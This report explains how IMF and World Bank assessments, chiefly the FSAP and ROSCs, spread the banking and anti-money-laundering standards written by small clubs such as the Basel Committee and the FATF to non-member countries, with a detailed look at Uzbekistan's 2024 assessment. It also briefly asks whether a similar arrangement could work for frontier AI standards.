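# How IMF and World Bank Assessments Spread Financial Rules Written by Small Groups of Countries, and Whether a Universal Institution Could Do the Same for Frontier AI

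## The groups that write financial rules and the institutions that almost every country belongs to

International financial standards set out how a country should run part of its financial system, such as how it should supervise its banks or what those banks must find out about their customers. Small groups of countries write many of the most important ones. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the standards for banks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Neither group has ever had members from more than about forty countries, yet governments that belong to neither have rewritten their laws to fit these standards. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, to which nearly every state belongs, have done much of the work of spreading the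 standards to those governments.

In this report, a "club" is a standard-writing body that admits only some states or authorities, and a "universal institution" is an international body open to almost every state.

### Who sits in the clubs

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich industrial countries, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. The Committee's own history traces the decision to turmoil in currency and banking markets, above all the failure of the West German bank Herstatt. More than twenty years later, the membership had hardly changed. The Committee's *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision, final version* (1997) lists the members as Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. These twelve countries agreed on the Basel Core Principles, a list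 of what a sound system of bank supervision must have, at a time when the IMF had 181 members. The Committee's *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (1997) describes the principles as "designed to be applied by all countries".

The large emerging economies joined the Basel Committee only after the financial crisis of 2008. In March 2009, the Committee invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, South Korea, Mexico and Russia, after the leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, called on standard-setters to review their membership (Basel Committee, 2009). Three months later it invited the G20 countries still missing (Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey), along with Hong Kong and Singapore (Basel Committee, 2009). Spain and the European Union have also joined. The Committee's *Organisation and governance* now lists 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions,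 the usual term in this field because Hong Kong and the European Union are not states. Russia's central bank is still on the list, but the Bank for International Settlements, which houses the Committee in Basel, has suspended its access to meetings.

The G7, the seven largest rich democracies, set up the FATF at its 1989 summit. In the 1990s the FATF's membership was wider than the Basel Committee's but not much more varied. The FATF's review of its work from 1992 to 1999 covers 26 member countries and jurisdictions: most of Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Turkey, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before Argentina, Brazil and Mexico joined in June 2000, no Latin American or African country was a member. The FATF now lists 40 members: 38 countries and jurisdictions and two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. The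 members suspended Russia in February 2023, and the suspension was still in force after the June 2026 meeting (FATF, 2026).

A third body has the job of coordinating the others. In 1999 the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors created the Financial Stability Forum. *Do Global Standards and Codes Prevent Financial Crises?* (Schneider 2005), a United Nations discussion paper, describes the Forum's members as authorities from selected industrial countries, Hong Kong and Singapore, together with international financial institutions and groups of supervisors. In 2009 the G20 replaced the Forum with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, the standard-setters, and the IMF and World Bank.

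Every country on the Basel Committee is also in the FATF. More than 150 IMF members belong to neither, although some, such as Poland and Kuwait, are represented indirectly through regional organisations. South Africa is the only African member of either group.

Non-members have some chance to be heard. The Basel Committee runs a consultative group in which supervisors from Angola, Ghana, Peru, Vietnam and many other non-member countries discuss new proposals at an early stage, and it must publish draft standards for comment, normally for 90 days. The FATF works with nine regional bodies that apply its standards to their own members, and in June 2026 Jamaica and Nigeria attended its meeting as guests from two of those bodies. But the Basel Committee and the FATF both decide by consensus among their members, so guests and consulted supervisors cannot block a decision.

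Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee considers how important a country's banks are to international financial stability when it chooses new members. That rule is sensible for a committee that wants to stay small and expert, but it means that most countries will never qualify.

### Why the texts bind nobody by law

A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to it, usually by signing and ratifying it. No state has ratified the Basel Core Principles or the FATF Recommendations. The Basel Committee's charter states that the Committee has no "formal supranational authority" and that its decisions "do not have legal force". The FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) and the FSB's charter also say that they are not intended to create legal rights or obligations.

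A promise holds members to the standards. Members of the Basel Committee commit to putting its standards into their own rules by an agreed date and letting other members review the result. FATF members commit to implementing the Recommendations fully and undergoing peer reviews, which the FATF publishes. The country's parliament or regulator then writes the standard into national rules, which bind the banks. A member that delays breaks no international law, but it has to explain itself to other members, whom it will meet again in a few months.

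Countries outside a group have not even promised to follow its rules. When the Basel Committee published its Core Principles in 1997, a supervisor in Moldova or Ghana had no legal duty to follow them and no colleagues on the Committee who would expect an explanation.

### What the IMF and the World Bank are

Unlike the clubs that write financial rules, the IMF and the World Bank rest on treaties, their Articles of Agreement, which almost every state has accepted. The IMF has 191 members, and Cuba and North Korea are among the few states outside it. Only IMF members may join the World Bank, and nearly all have.

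Membership is close to equal, but voting is not. Each IMF member has a quota, a sum that depends largely on the size and openness of its economy and that fixes how much it pays in. The IMF counts quotas in its own unit, the special drawing right (SDR), and derives votes from them:

votes = basic votes + (quota in SDR ÷ 100,000)

Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5 percent of the total. Members also get one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, so a quota of SDR 200 million adds 2,000 votes and a quota of SDR 80 billion adds 800,000. The United States holds roughly 16.5 percent of all votes. The most important decisions, such as a change in quotas, need 85 percent, so it can block them alone. The World Bank allocates votes in much the same way, using shares in its capital instead of quotas.

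Day-to-day power in each institution lies with an Executive Board of 25 directors. The largest members have a director to themselves. The rest form groups, and each group's director casts all of its votes as a block. Moldova, for instance, shares a director at the IMF with a group that the Netherlands and Belgium lead, and both of those countries sit on the Basel Committee. The Board seldom takes a formal vote, but everyone in the room knows how the numbers would fall. (Whether approval by such a board makes a club's rule any more legitimate for Moldova is a separate matter.)

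The IMF lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency. It pays out each loan in installments, and the government must carry out policy commitments it made when it took the loan to receive the next one. The World Bank lends for longer-term development, including roads, schools and reforms of the financial system, and also attaches conditions to some of its loans.

The IMF also deals with countries that never borrow from it. Article IV of its founding treaty obliges every member to consult with it on economic policy, normally once a year. In an Article IV consultation, IMF economists visit the country, question officials at the finance ministry and the central bank, and write a report, which the Executive Board discusses. The member does not have to follow the IMF's advice. Since 1999 the IMF and the World Bank have also run a much deeper examination of countries' financial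 systems, which most members may decline. According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*, the results feed into the Article IV consultation, and the Board discusses the two reports together.

In most countries, the IMF has a treaty relationship with the government, a regular reason to visit, and money to lend, while the groups that write financial rules have none of these.

### What a conduit is

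A conduit is a universal institution that spreads a club's standard to countries outside the club, though it did not write the standard itself.

"Without having written it" means that the club's members decide on the text, although the universal institution may influence it. Under the FATF's mandate, the IMF and the World Bank help develop its standards and may join its working groups. But neither is a member of the FATF, and its members adopt the final text.

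An institution "carries" a standard when it uses that standard in its own dealings with countries. It can write some of the standards it carries and act as a conduit for others. The IMF (2023) lists both kinds among the standards it works with. The IMF wrote the Fiscal Transparency Code and the standards for publishing economic data, but it is a conduit for the Basel Core Principles for banks and the FATF Recommendations, which small groups of countries wrote.

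This distinguishes a conduit from bodies that write, enforce or only publicise rules. The Basel Committee writes rules. A body that enforces rules can penalise someone for breaking them, as a national supervisor does when it takes away a bank's licence. The IMF has no such power over a country that ignores the Core Principles. It can withhold the next part of a loan, but then it is enforcing an agreement that the government itself made, and it cannot do this to a government that does not borrow. The Financial Stability Institute, which the Basel Committee and the Bank for International Settlements created together, only publicises rules. It holds regional meetings where senior officials hear about new standards, but it does not send anyone to check whether they apply them.

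A group that writes financial rules can also influence non-members without going through an institution like the IMF or World Bank. In June 2026 the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to its "grey list", the public list of countries under increased monitoring, and removed Algeria and Namibia. None of the four is an FATF member. The Basel Committee has no such list, so it relies more on such institutions to spread its standards to non-members.

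### Four ways to carry a rule

A universal institution such as the IMF or World Bank can spread a small group's rules in four ways. Its board can endorse a rule as the standard for the institution's own work. The institution can send experts to assess a country's laws and practice against the rule. It can make the next part of a loan depend on the country taking some step towards meeting the rule. And it can pay, usually with donors' money, for experts to help a country adopt the rule by drafting the law or training the supervisors.

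Moldova belongs to the IMF and the World Bank but not to the Basel Committee or the FATF, and its central bank is not listed even in the Basel Committee's consultative group. The first channel applies to Moldova because the IMF's Executive Board has endorsed the FATF Recommendations for the IMF's work on money laundering, which covers all members. The second is the FSAP. Moldova's authorities asked for an assessment, and the IMF's 2025 programme for the country included how effectively the National Bank of Moldova regulates and supervises banks. The third applies whenever Moldova borrows from the IMF, as it has done repeatedly. Countries were supposed to adopt the standards voluntarily, but Schneider observed in 2005 that conditions for implementing some of them were "gradually creeping into Fund programmes". The fourth, technical assistance, tends to follow an assessment, because governments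 are responsible for acting on the recommendations and many ask the IMF or another international body for help.

The four channels differ considerably in force. Endorsement places no direct obligation on Moldova. An assessment produces a judgment that its government may find awkward, a loan condition puts money at stake, and technical assistance makes it easier to do what the other three encourage.

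### Two questions

Many countries outside the groups that write the Basel and FATF standards now have laws that follow them, but this alone shows little about whether IMF and World Bank assessments changed what those countries do. A government may pass a law and not apply it. It may also have acted for reasons unrelated to the IMF or the World Bank, such as fear of the grey list or a wish to reassure foreign banks. An answer has to separate law from practice, and the effect of the assessments from that of other pressures to adopt the same rules.

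The other question is whether the arrangement could work again for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in very few countries build these models, so a small group of states may well write the first serious international standards for them. Most governments would again receive standards they had not helped write. Could an existing universal institution assess countries against such standards, and what would lead a government to let the assessors in?

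## How a small group's text became a benchmark for every country

By the end of 2000, World Bank staff had assessed corporate governance (the rules on how boards and shareholders control companies) in India, Malaysia, Poland, Turkey and Zimbabwe, according to the World Bank's *International Financial Architecture* (2001). They judged these countries against principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of about thirty mostly rich countries. Poland and Turkey were members, but India, Malaysia and Zimbabwe were not. For those three, the principles were a benchmark, meaning a text against which others may judge a country that neither wrote nor signed it.

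A text becomes a benchmark for countries only if someone picks it from the many on offer and outsiders are willing to report on how each country compares with it. In finance, a handful of governments and the executive boards of the IMF and World Bank made most of those choices between October 1998 and early 2001. The result is known as the Standards and Codes Initiative.

### From the Asian crisis to a list of standards

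Thailand devalued its currency in July 1997, and within months Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Korea were in financial trouble too. Officials in rich countries largely blamed the affected countries' supervisors for letting banks take reckless risks, and their governments for publishing too little for investors to notice. On 30 October 1998, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors declared that the crisis had exposed weaknesses in emerging markets and in the international financial system. Much of their program consisted of standards for countries to meet.

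The ministers called on every country that takes part in global capital markets to commit to the international codes, and promised to follow the IMF's transparency codes themselves. They asked the IMF to monitor the codes in its Article IV consultations and publish the results for each member. The G7 governments held nearly half the votes at the IMF. *Group-Of-Seven Financial Reform Initiative*, by the UN official Herman (1998), notes that their directors sent the rest of the Executive Board a joint memorandum the same day, proposing priorities for its work.

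The IMF and the World Bank had their own reason to favor standards. According to *Developing global standards*, a scholarly chapter on the two institutions' turn to benchmarks, critics in the mid-1990s had come to see the rigid economic prescriptions attached to their loans as failures. Standards and best practices were more flexible and let the institutions keep giving universal advice.

The IMF began trial assessments in January 1999. It first called the results "transparency reports", but its staff argued in *Reports on Observance of Standards and Codes* that the name no longer fitted documents that judged whether countries observed standards. The IMF settled on Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes, or ROSC. Each ROSC, also called a module, normally covers one policy area in one country.

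The Financial Stability Forum already kept a compendium of 43 standards, and its members had proposed enough additions to bring the total to 64. In September 1999 the Forum asked a task force under Andrew Sheng, Hong Kong's securities regulator, to choose which ones to use. Officials from China, India, Mexico and South Africa served on it, along with others from rich countries, the standard-setters, the IMF and the World Bank. Outside the G7, the Forum itself drew national officials only from Australia, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Singapore, according to Investment Executive's 1999 article *Task force to implement international financial standards established*.

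A task force of the Financial Stability Forum picked twelve key standards, and the Forum endorsed them in March 2000. The Forum's *Issues Paper of the Task Force on Implementation of Standards* (2000) describes the standard-setters as the right people to approve a text on technical grounds, but gives the IMF a role that is, in effect, a conduit for the standards. Because the IMF had "universal membership", support from its ministerial committee could create "a sense of collective ownership and peer pressure".

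The IMF's Board took up the matter on 29 January 2001 and the World Bank's on 1 February. They recognised eleven of the Forum's twelve areas and added the last, which covered the FATF Recommendations, in November 2002. The table shows the full list from the IMF and World Bank's *International Standards* (2003).

| Policy area | Author of the standard | Kind of author | Who usually assessed countries |
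|---|---|---|---|
| Data publication | IMF | **IMF itself** | IMF |
| Fiscal transparency | IMF | **IMF itself** | IMF |
| Monetary and financial policy transparency | IMF | **IMF itself** | Both, in the FSAP |
| Banking supervision | Basel Committee | **Club** | Both, in the FSAP |
| Securities regulation | International Organization of Securities Commissions | Association with wide membership | Both, in the FSAP |
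| Insurance supervision | International Association of Insurance Supervisors | Association with wide membership | Both, in the FSAP |
| Payment systems | Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems (central banks) | **Club** | Both, in the FSAP |
| Money laundering and terrorist financing | FATF | **Club** | Both, in the FSAP; pilot project with other assessors |
| Corporate governance | OECD | **Club** | World Bank |
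| Accounting | International Accounting Standards Board | Private body | World Bank |
| Auditing | International Federation of Accountants | Private body | World Bank |
| Insolvency and creditor rights | World Bank, with the UN Commission on International Trade Law | **World Bank itself**, with a UN body | World Bank |

Clubs wrote only four of the twelve standards, so the initiative did more than spread club rules. The securities commissions' organisation, for example, had members from more than 100 countries. But every FSAP at the time included an assessment against one club's text, the Basel Core Principles, whereas assessors covered securities and insurance only where those markets mattered.

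The IMF and the World Bank divided the work according to what each already did. The IMF assessed data and fiscal transparency, and the World Bank assessed corporate governance, accounting, auditing and insolvency. They assessed the financial sector jointly through the FSAP, except in advanced economies, where the IMF worked alone.

### What the Boards meant by "useful"

In practice, the Boards were instructing staff on which texts to use, not adopting rules for their members. According to the IMF's *Assessing the Implementation of Standards* (2001), the directors recognised the areas and their standards as "useful to the operational work" of the two institutions, and agreed that staff would assess countries against them "as appropriate". The IMF's directors kept the power to change the list of standards, in consultation with the World Bank. A government could still decline to adopt a standard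 or decline a ROSC.

The wording left open how much pressure a "useful" standard would put on a member. Under the staff's plan, the Article IV consultation would take into account a member's progress on the listed standards, and if a government refused a ROSC, the staff would look for the information elsewhere. Many directors objected that this would bring some standards "closer to becoming an obligation of members", but on balance the Board accepted the plan.

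Some directors were also unhappy with how the standards were developed, and wanted every member to help shape the work. They were told that the Board, on which every member is represented, would regularly review the list of standards and the way assessments worked. The Board can leave a small group's text off the list or refuse to recognise a new version, but it cannot rewrite the text.

The lists of the Boards and of the FSB, the Forum's successor, also support each other. The FSB's *Key Standards* now requires a text to be relevant to stability, applicable nearly everywhere, flexible, open to assessment and "broadly endorsed". A standard can meet the last criterion because its author has a wide membership or consulted widely, or because the IMF and the World Bank have endorsed it. A small group's text can therefore count as broadly endorsed because of two Board decisions. The Boards, in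 turn, drew their original list largely from the Forum's work.

### The other explanation of the crisis

The case for this list depended partly on a diagnosis that some economists thought was wrong. Robert Wade, a political economist and one of the most persistent of these critics, argued in *Gestalt Shift* (1999) that investor panic fitted the facts better than domestic weakness did. Households in the Asian economies saved heavily, and banks lent the savings to companies, which therefore carried a lot of debt. This worked while capital stayed in the country. In the 1990s governments opened their economies to foreign capital without building the controls on banks that this required, which exposed a heavily indebted system to lenders who could pull out at any moment.

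Wade and Veneroso's *The Asian Crisis* made a related point in 1998. The property losses of Thailand's banks were already "widely acknowledged" in 1996 and 1997, yet there were few signs of an impending crisis, and bank lending to Asia rose to a record. If lenders knew about the losses and went on lending, more published data would not obviously have stopped them, which weakens the case for better disclosure as the cure.

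On this view, reform should have started with the international banks that lent freely and then pulled out, the supervisors in rich countries who allowed it, and the policy of opening economies to short-term capital before they were ready. Changes to the borrowers' laws would come later. *Financial Regime Change*, an essay Wade wrote about a decade after the crisis, describes what happened instead as a "standards-surveillance-compliance" system, drafted by a US-led group of governments and institutions, that relied on financial firms to reward countries that complied.

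Each side's explanation served its own interests. Wade remarked in a working paper that outsiders blamed national actors, while the governments of the crisis countries blamed outsiders. Many of the lenders were based in G7 countries, so a diagnosis that sent assessors to Jakarta and Bangkok suited the G7 governments. Their interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it does not refute it. The two accounts also overlap, because Wade's own includes weak control of domestic banks. The main question is whether that weakness would have led to a collapse without the surge of foreign money and its sudden withdrawal.

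The initiative's defenders never claimed that standards would have been enough. BIS (2001), a review from the Bank for International Settlements, said that standards can make domestic financial systems less prone to crisis. IMF and World Bank staff wrote in 2003 that progress on standards could reduce the risk of crises but not eliminate it. The defenders also had an answer to the point about capital flows. The G7 ministers had said that countries should open their capital markets carefully and in sequence, with sound supervision in place. On that view, a country that wants foreign capital needs something like the Core Principles whichever diagnosis is right.

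The rich countries also addressed lenders. The 1998 declaration called for work on disclosure by investment banks and hedge funds, and *G-7 Plan for Financial Reform* (Herman 1999) described shifting lending risk among those involved as one of the plan's two aims. In 2000 the Forum published reports on capital flows and on highly leveraged institutions, which *Useful Diagnosis* (Wahl and Waldow 2000), written for a German campaign group, criticised for proposing the wrong remedies. The U.S. Treasury published U.S. self-assessments against the key standards on its *Standards and Codes* page, as a sign of the country's commitment to them.

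These replies address the charge of neglect better than the charge of imbalance. None of the twelve areas dealt with international capital flows as such, so no ROSC would assess whether a country's banks were making too many short-term loans to a smaller economy. The incentives were also lopsided. The Financial Stability Forum task force considered offering better terms on official loans to countries that made progress, but conceded that this would give "no leverage" over economies that did not need the money. Schneider also discussed why the proposed incentives might not work on industrialised countries in *Issues in Implementing Standards and Codes*, a paper for the G24 group of developing countries.

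For their 2011 review, IMF and World Bank staff examined statistically whether countries that adhered more closely to the standards had suffered less in the 2008 global financial crisis. According to the IMF's *Scope and Focus of the 2017 Review of the Standards and Codes*, the analysis "did not yield strong results". The staff pointed out that grades measure minimum standards across many principles, not all of which matter equally for resilience. Their case studies did find that ROSCs had correctly identified many of the weaknesses that later hurt countries, but that governments and the two institutions had often done too little about them. The same paper claims in a heading that compliance has made the international financial system more resilient, but its evidence supports only the weaker claim that assessors with these benchmarks could find real faults.

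### The list since 2001

The number of assessments grew quickly at first. In March 2000 the Forum's task force counted nearly 50 finished modules, on 15 economies. By the end of 2002 the IMF and World Bank had produced 343, on 89 economies, just under half of the membership. Of those modules, 217 covered the financial sector, 54 fiscal transparency, 32 data, and the remaining 40 the World Bank's four areas.

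The pace of first assessments peaked in the fiscal year that ended in April 2003. After its next review, the IMF (2005) reported that the total two years later was 593 first assessments in 122 countries. The directors left the scope of the initiative unchanged. They judged that it had identified weaknesses well but had not yet had much effect on whether countries carried out reforms. They were also disappointed that investors made so little direct use of the reports. This was a serious problem because the initiative relied on markets to reward countries that were assessed well. By 2011, the staff found that investors were using ROSCs even less.

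The 2005 review also shows how a benchmark can change while the list stays the same. The OECD had revised its corporate governance principles, and the directors agreed to recognise the new version. A country outside the OECD could then be assessed against different principles even if its own company law had not changed.

By the end of 2010 the two institutions had completed 1,077 assessments in 162 countries or regions, but the IMF (2011) reported that the annual number had fallen by nearly half from its peak. The decline was partly natural because many countries had already had their first assessments. A summary of the staff paper for that review also attributed it to the IMF's downsizing, changed priorities in its departments and fewer ROSCs in each FSAP.

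The 2011 review made the first substantial change to the areas themselves. The financial crisis had shown that the list had no adequate standard for winding up a failing bank or protecting its depositors. The FSB therefore created a new area for crisis resolution and deposit insurance, and merged accounting with auditing, which kept the total at twelve. The IMF's directors supported both decisions. For deposit insurance, they endorsed principles from the International Association of Deposit Insurers. The FSB wrote the crisis resolution standard, the Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes, so it now wrote one of the key standards as well as selecting them.

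IMF directors endorsed the Key Attributes, as they apply to banks, only in July 2017. According to the IMF's *The 2017 Joint Review of the Standards and Codes Initiative* (2017), they found no major gaps in the list of standards and left most of the detailed review to the staff responsible for each policy area, although a few directors feared that the framework would fragment. The review counted 1,676 "outputs" for 177 countries by the end of 2016. This total includes technical notes and other papers, so it is not comparable with the earlier figures; an IMF count from a few months before put ROSCs alone at 1,396. Production of formal ROSCs had fallen sharply since 2011, and the work had shifted towards countries with systemically important financial sectors.

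The twelve areas have changed little since then. The main difference is that the FSB's current list includes a voluntary transparency code for central banks, which was not among the standards in 2017. The list still includes the Basel Core Principles and the FATF's measures against money laundering.

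## What an assessment does, from the first mission to the published grade

An assessment under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) covers a country's whole financial system, and grading the country against an international standard is only part of it. Since 2009 the IMF has divided the work into three "pillars". In the first, risk analysis, economists work out what could set off a financial crisis and whether the country's banks would survive it. In the second, oversight, they examine the rules for financial firms and the agencies that supervise them. The third, the safety net, covers what happens when a bank fails, including deposit insurance and emergency central bank loans.

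The clubs' standards matter mainly for oversight and the safety net. Risk analysis is based on the IMF's own models and the country's data, so a government can learn a lot from an FSAP even if it has no interest in the Basel Committee.

### From the request to publication

Most countries have an FSAP because their government asked for one, but the IMF requires 47 members with systemically important financial sectors to undergo the stability part at regular intervals. Grading against a standard is voluntary even for those 47, according to the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*.

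IMF staff start with an internal note on what recent Article IV consultations found about the financial sector. They also draw up a risk assessment matrix, which lists the events that could damage the system and how the damage would spread. The matrix includes unlikely but plausible disasters, whereas ordinary surveillance concentrates on more likely events, according to the IMF staff background paper on scope for the *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (Oura, Eckhold and colleagues, 2021). Staff and the government then agree on the topics and on whether the team will grade the country against any standard.

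The country's officials do much of the preparation. The bank supervisor writes a self-assessment against the Core Principles, answers questionnaires, and gathers laws, internal manuals and data on individual banks. It may have to translate some of this material.

The IMF still runs the main mission alone in advanced economies and usually runs it jointly with the World Bank elsewhere. In joint missions since 2009, the IMF has been responsible for stability and the World Bank for development. The joint team for Uzbekistan's first FSAP, in 2024, covered topics that included small firms' access to finance and the state's role in the financial sector, according to the country's central bank. A team interviews supervisors, ministries, bankers and auditors, and depends on their candour. When the pandemic forced the IMF to hold missions by video, 62 percent of the staff it surveyed in the department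 that runs FSAPs found them less effective than normal missions. They mostly blamed the difficulty of building rapport and holding sensitive conversations.

Meanwhile, the team's economists run stress tests. They take the banks' balance sheets, assume a severe shock such as a deep recession, and estimate what would be left of each bank's capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses:

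capital ratio after the shock = (capital + income − losses) ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and other assets, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. Suppose a bank has capital of 15 and risk-weighted assets of 100. If it loses 8 and earns 2 during the recession, and its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its capital ratio falls from 15 percent to 9 percent. The team then compares that figure with the legal minimum. It may also examine how trouble would spread from one institution to another. The IMF's *Portugal* (2026), for instance, covers links between institutions as well as whether banks would have enough capital and ready cash.

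Some countries already run sophisticated stress tests of their own. In a 2019 review for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, Caprio suggested that the team should only review those tests. Oura and colleagues disagreed, arguing that most authorities value an independent test, and that national tests usually look at banks one at a time and leave out how trouble spreads from one bank to another.

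At the end of the mission, the team gives the authorities a confidential aide-mémoire, a draft of its findings and recommendations. Officials can correct facts and contest judgments before anything goes to Washington. The team then writes separate reports for the two institutions' boards, and the public sees them only if the country consents. Even then, the IMF may delete information that could move markets.

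| Document | What it contains | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Aide-mémoire | Confidential draft findings and recommendations | The country's authorities |
| Financial System Stability Assessment (FSSA) | Main findings on stability | IMF Executive Board |
| Financial Sector Assessment (FSA) | Main findings on development, where the World Bank takes part | World Bank Board |
| Detailed Assessment Report | Findings and a grade for each principle of one standard | Supervisors |
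| Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSC) | Summary of the detailed assessment, without the grades | Boards and the public |
| Technical note | Review of a chosen topic, without grades | The authorities responsible for the topic |

In 2006 the Independent Evaluation Office put the direct cost of a first assessment at about $668,000. The IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021) reports that the program carries out 12 to 14 assessments a year, using about 3 percent of the IMF's direct spending. The cost of each assessment varies with the size and complexity of the financial system. If the IMF shared 13 assessments a year equally among its 191 members, each would have one about every fifteen years. By 2021, 157 members had been assessed at least once, individually or as part of a region.

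### How assessors grade bank supervision

The Basel Committee published the current 29 Basel Core Principles in April 2024. The first 13 concern the supervisor, including its powers, independence and methods. The rest concern what the supervisor should require of banks, such as enough capital and honest accounts.

The Basel Committee lists essential criteria under each principle, which are the minimum for every country. It sometimes adds additional criteria, which are best practices for countries with more complex banks. The Committee recommends two assessors with strong supervisory backgrounds. They give each principle one of four grades, based on the essential criteria alone unless the country asks for more.

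A country is compliant with a principle if it meets every applicable essential criterion without significant deficiencies. It is largely compliant if the shortcomings are minor and cast no doubt on the supervisor's ability and intention to fix them. It is materially non-compliant if the shortcomings are severe, for example because supervisors have plainly not made existing rules work. It is non-compliant, the lowest grade, if it has done nothing substantive about the principle, has missed several criteria or has clearly ineffective supervision. Assessors can also mark a principle as not applicable. The Committee concedes that the gap between largely compliant and materially non-compliant is wide, but it wants to force assessors to make a clear statement.

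To earn a good grade, a country has to enforce good laws as well as pass them. The assessors ask how often the supervisor inspected banks, how many times it ordered a bank to correct something, and how many licence applications it turned down. They disregard reforms that have not yet taken effect. A government therefore gains little by rushing a bill through parliament in the month before the mission, unless supervisors have had time to use it.

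Assessors do not give an overall grade. They expect more of a country with many large, complex banks than of one with a few small ones, so the same grade can reflect different demands. The Basel Committee warns against comparing countries by counting grades and tells readers to pay more attention to the commentary. ROSCs leave the grades out for the same reason. A country that does not publish its detailed report must still attach the ROSC to its FSAP reports, so outsiders can read about the weaknesses without seeing the grades.

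### Uzbekistan's first assessment

Uzbekistan belongs to neither the Basel Committee nor the FATF. Nine of its 36 banks are state-owned, and those nine hold 67 percent of banking assets. Two assessors, Erika Balaikiene of the IMF and Ezio Caruso of the World Bank, examined the country's bank supervision in November 2024. The central bank asked them to use the new 2024 text and to comment on the additional criteria but grade only on the essential ones.

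The resulting report, the IMF's *Republic of Uzbekistan Financial Sector Assessment Program Detailed Assessment of Observance* (2025), appeared nine months later and runs to more than 300 pages. The assessors found Uzbekistan compliant with 4 principles, largely compliant with 16, materially non-compliant with 9 and non-compliant with none.

Principle 2 requires an independent supervisor. Uzbekistan's constitution guarantees the central bank's independence, but another law requires the central bank to agree its regulations with the Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The Chamber's members include private banks, which therefore have a say in the rules meant to restrain them. The Ministry of Justice can also refuse to register a regulation if it considers the restrictions excessive. The IMF reported that this process had sometimes delayed new rules for banks. The central bank must also carry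 out development programs, which may conflict with keeping banks safe.

The assessors graded Principle 2 materially non-compliant and described "a material gap between de jure and de facto independence". They recommended removing the need for the Chamber's agreement, narrowing the ministry's power to refuse registration, and requiring the reasons to be made public when the head of the central bank's board is removed. These changes require legislation, so an assessment of the supervisor can lead to recommendations that only parliament, and not the central bank, can carry out.

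Principle 18 covers bad loans and the money that banks set aside for them. At the end of 2023, Uzbek banks classed 4.2 percent of their loans as non-performing under national rules. Under international accounting rules, 7.8 percent were impaired, meaning there was evidence that the borrower would not repay in full. Part of the gap came from the national rules, which, for example, let a bank change the terms of a loan once without downgrading it and did not count some later concessions as restructuring. Another part came from how banks applied the rules. The rules covered borrowers who were unlikely to pay, but the assessors found that banks commonly reported only those already 90 days late.

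This principle also received a grade of materially non-compliant. The IMF recommended that the central bank widen the definition to include all impaired loans. It also wanted borrowers to pay on time for a minimum period before a bank could class their loans as healthy again. The classification matters because a bank that recognises too few bad loans usually sets aside too little money for them and appears to have more capital than it has.

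A new rule does little by itself to raise a grade, as the assessment of interest rate risk (Principle 23) shows. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice registered amendments that treated interest rate risk on banks' ordinary lending as a separate risk, but they were not due to take effect until April. The assessors found too little evidence that anyone was supervising this risk and graded the principle materially non-compliant.

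In its published reply, the central bank accepted much of the criticism but disputed some of the grades. It argued that the assessors had overlooked how much data it collects from banks (Principle 10), and had penalised it under both Principles 10 and 12 for a lack of reporting on whole banking groups. The second objection has some force because the Basel Committee tells assessors to avoid double-counting where they can, and these assessors had done so between Principles 1 and 2. They still left the grades for Principles 10 and 12 at materially non-compliant. The Committee's guidance gives the country a right of reply but says that the assessment should not be negotiated.

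### The Core Principles and the capital accords

The assessors graded Uzbekistan materially non-compliant with Principle 16, capital adequacy, even though its capital requirement exceeds the Basel Committee's minimum. The country requires banks to hold capital worth 13 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and at the start of 2024 the banking system as a whole had 17.5 percent.

FSAP assessors grade countries against the Core Principles, which are meant for all banks everywhere, not against Basel II or III as such. Basel I, II and III are the same committee's capital accords, which set detailed rules on how much capital banks must hold and how to calculate it. The Committee's members agree to apply the current accord to their internationally active banks.

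Principle 16 links the two texts. It requires that capital requirements, at least for internationally active banks, be no less stringent than the applicable Basel standards. But in a footnote, the Basel Committee says that a country can comply with the Core Principles without implementing the Basel rules, which bind only countries that have declared that they "voluntarily implemented" them. Without this footnote, Principle 16 would make Basel III compulsory for any country whose banks operate internationally.

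A country that has made no such declaration must still meet the principle's other essential criteria:

- Banks must calculate their capital and keep to a required level, and the definition of capital must emphasise funds that can absorb losses while the bank is still operating.
- Requirements must reflect how risky and how important each bank is, and the supervisor must have the power to demand more capital for particular risks.
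- The supervisor must be able to make banks plan their capital ahead, including through stress tests.
- The law must require, or the supervisor must be able to impose, a simple limit on borrowing that ignores how risky the assets are.

The last criterion is new as an explicit demand, and it can be read in two ways. Under the Committee's wording, it seems to be enough for the supervisor to have the power to impose a simple measure. IMF staff took a stricter view when they asked their Board to endorse the revised text, writing in a footnote that countries outside Basel III "will have to introduce a leverage ratio" and that it should be consistent with the Basel Framework, the Committee's collected standards. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, without risk weights. An assessor who follows the IMF staff's reading would be applying part of Basel III to a country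 that never adopted it.

Uzbekistan had declared that it had implemented Basel III, so the assessors checked its rules against that standard in detail. The central bank set a risk weight of 75 percent for loans to microfinance institutions, but the assessors believed the Basel rules required 100 percent. With a capital requirement of 13 percent, a bank lending 100 to one of these institutions needed 9.75 in capital instead of 13. The assessors also found that about a third of the lower-quality layer of capital was debt without the required terms allowing the authorities to cancel it or turn it into shares in a crisis.

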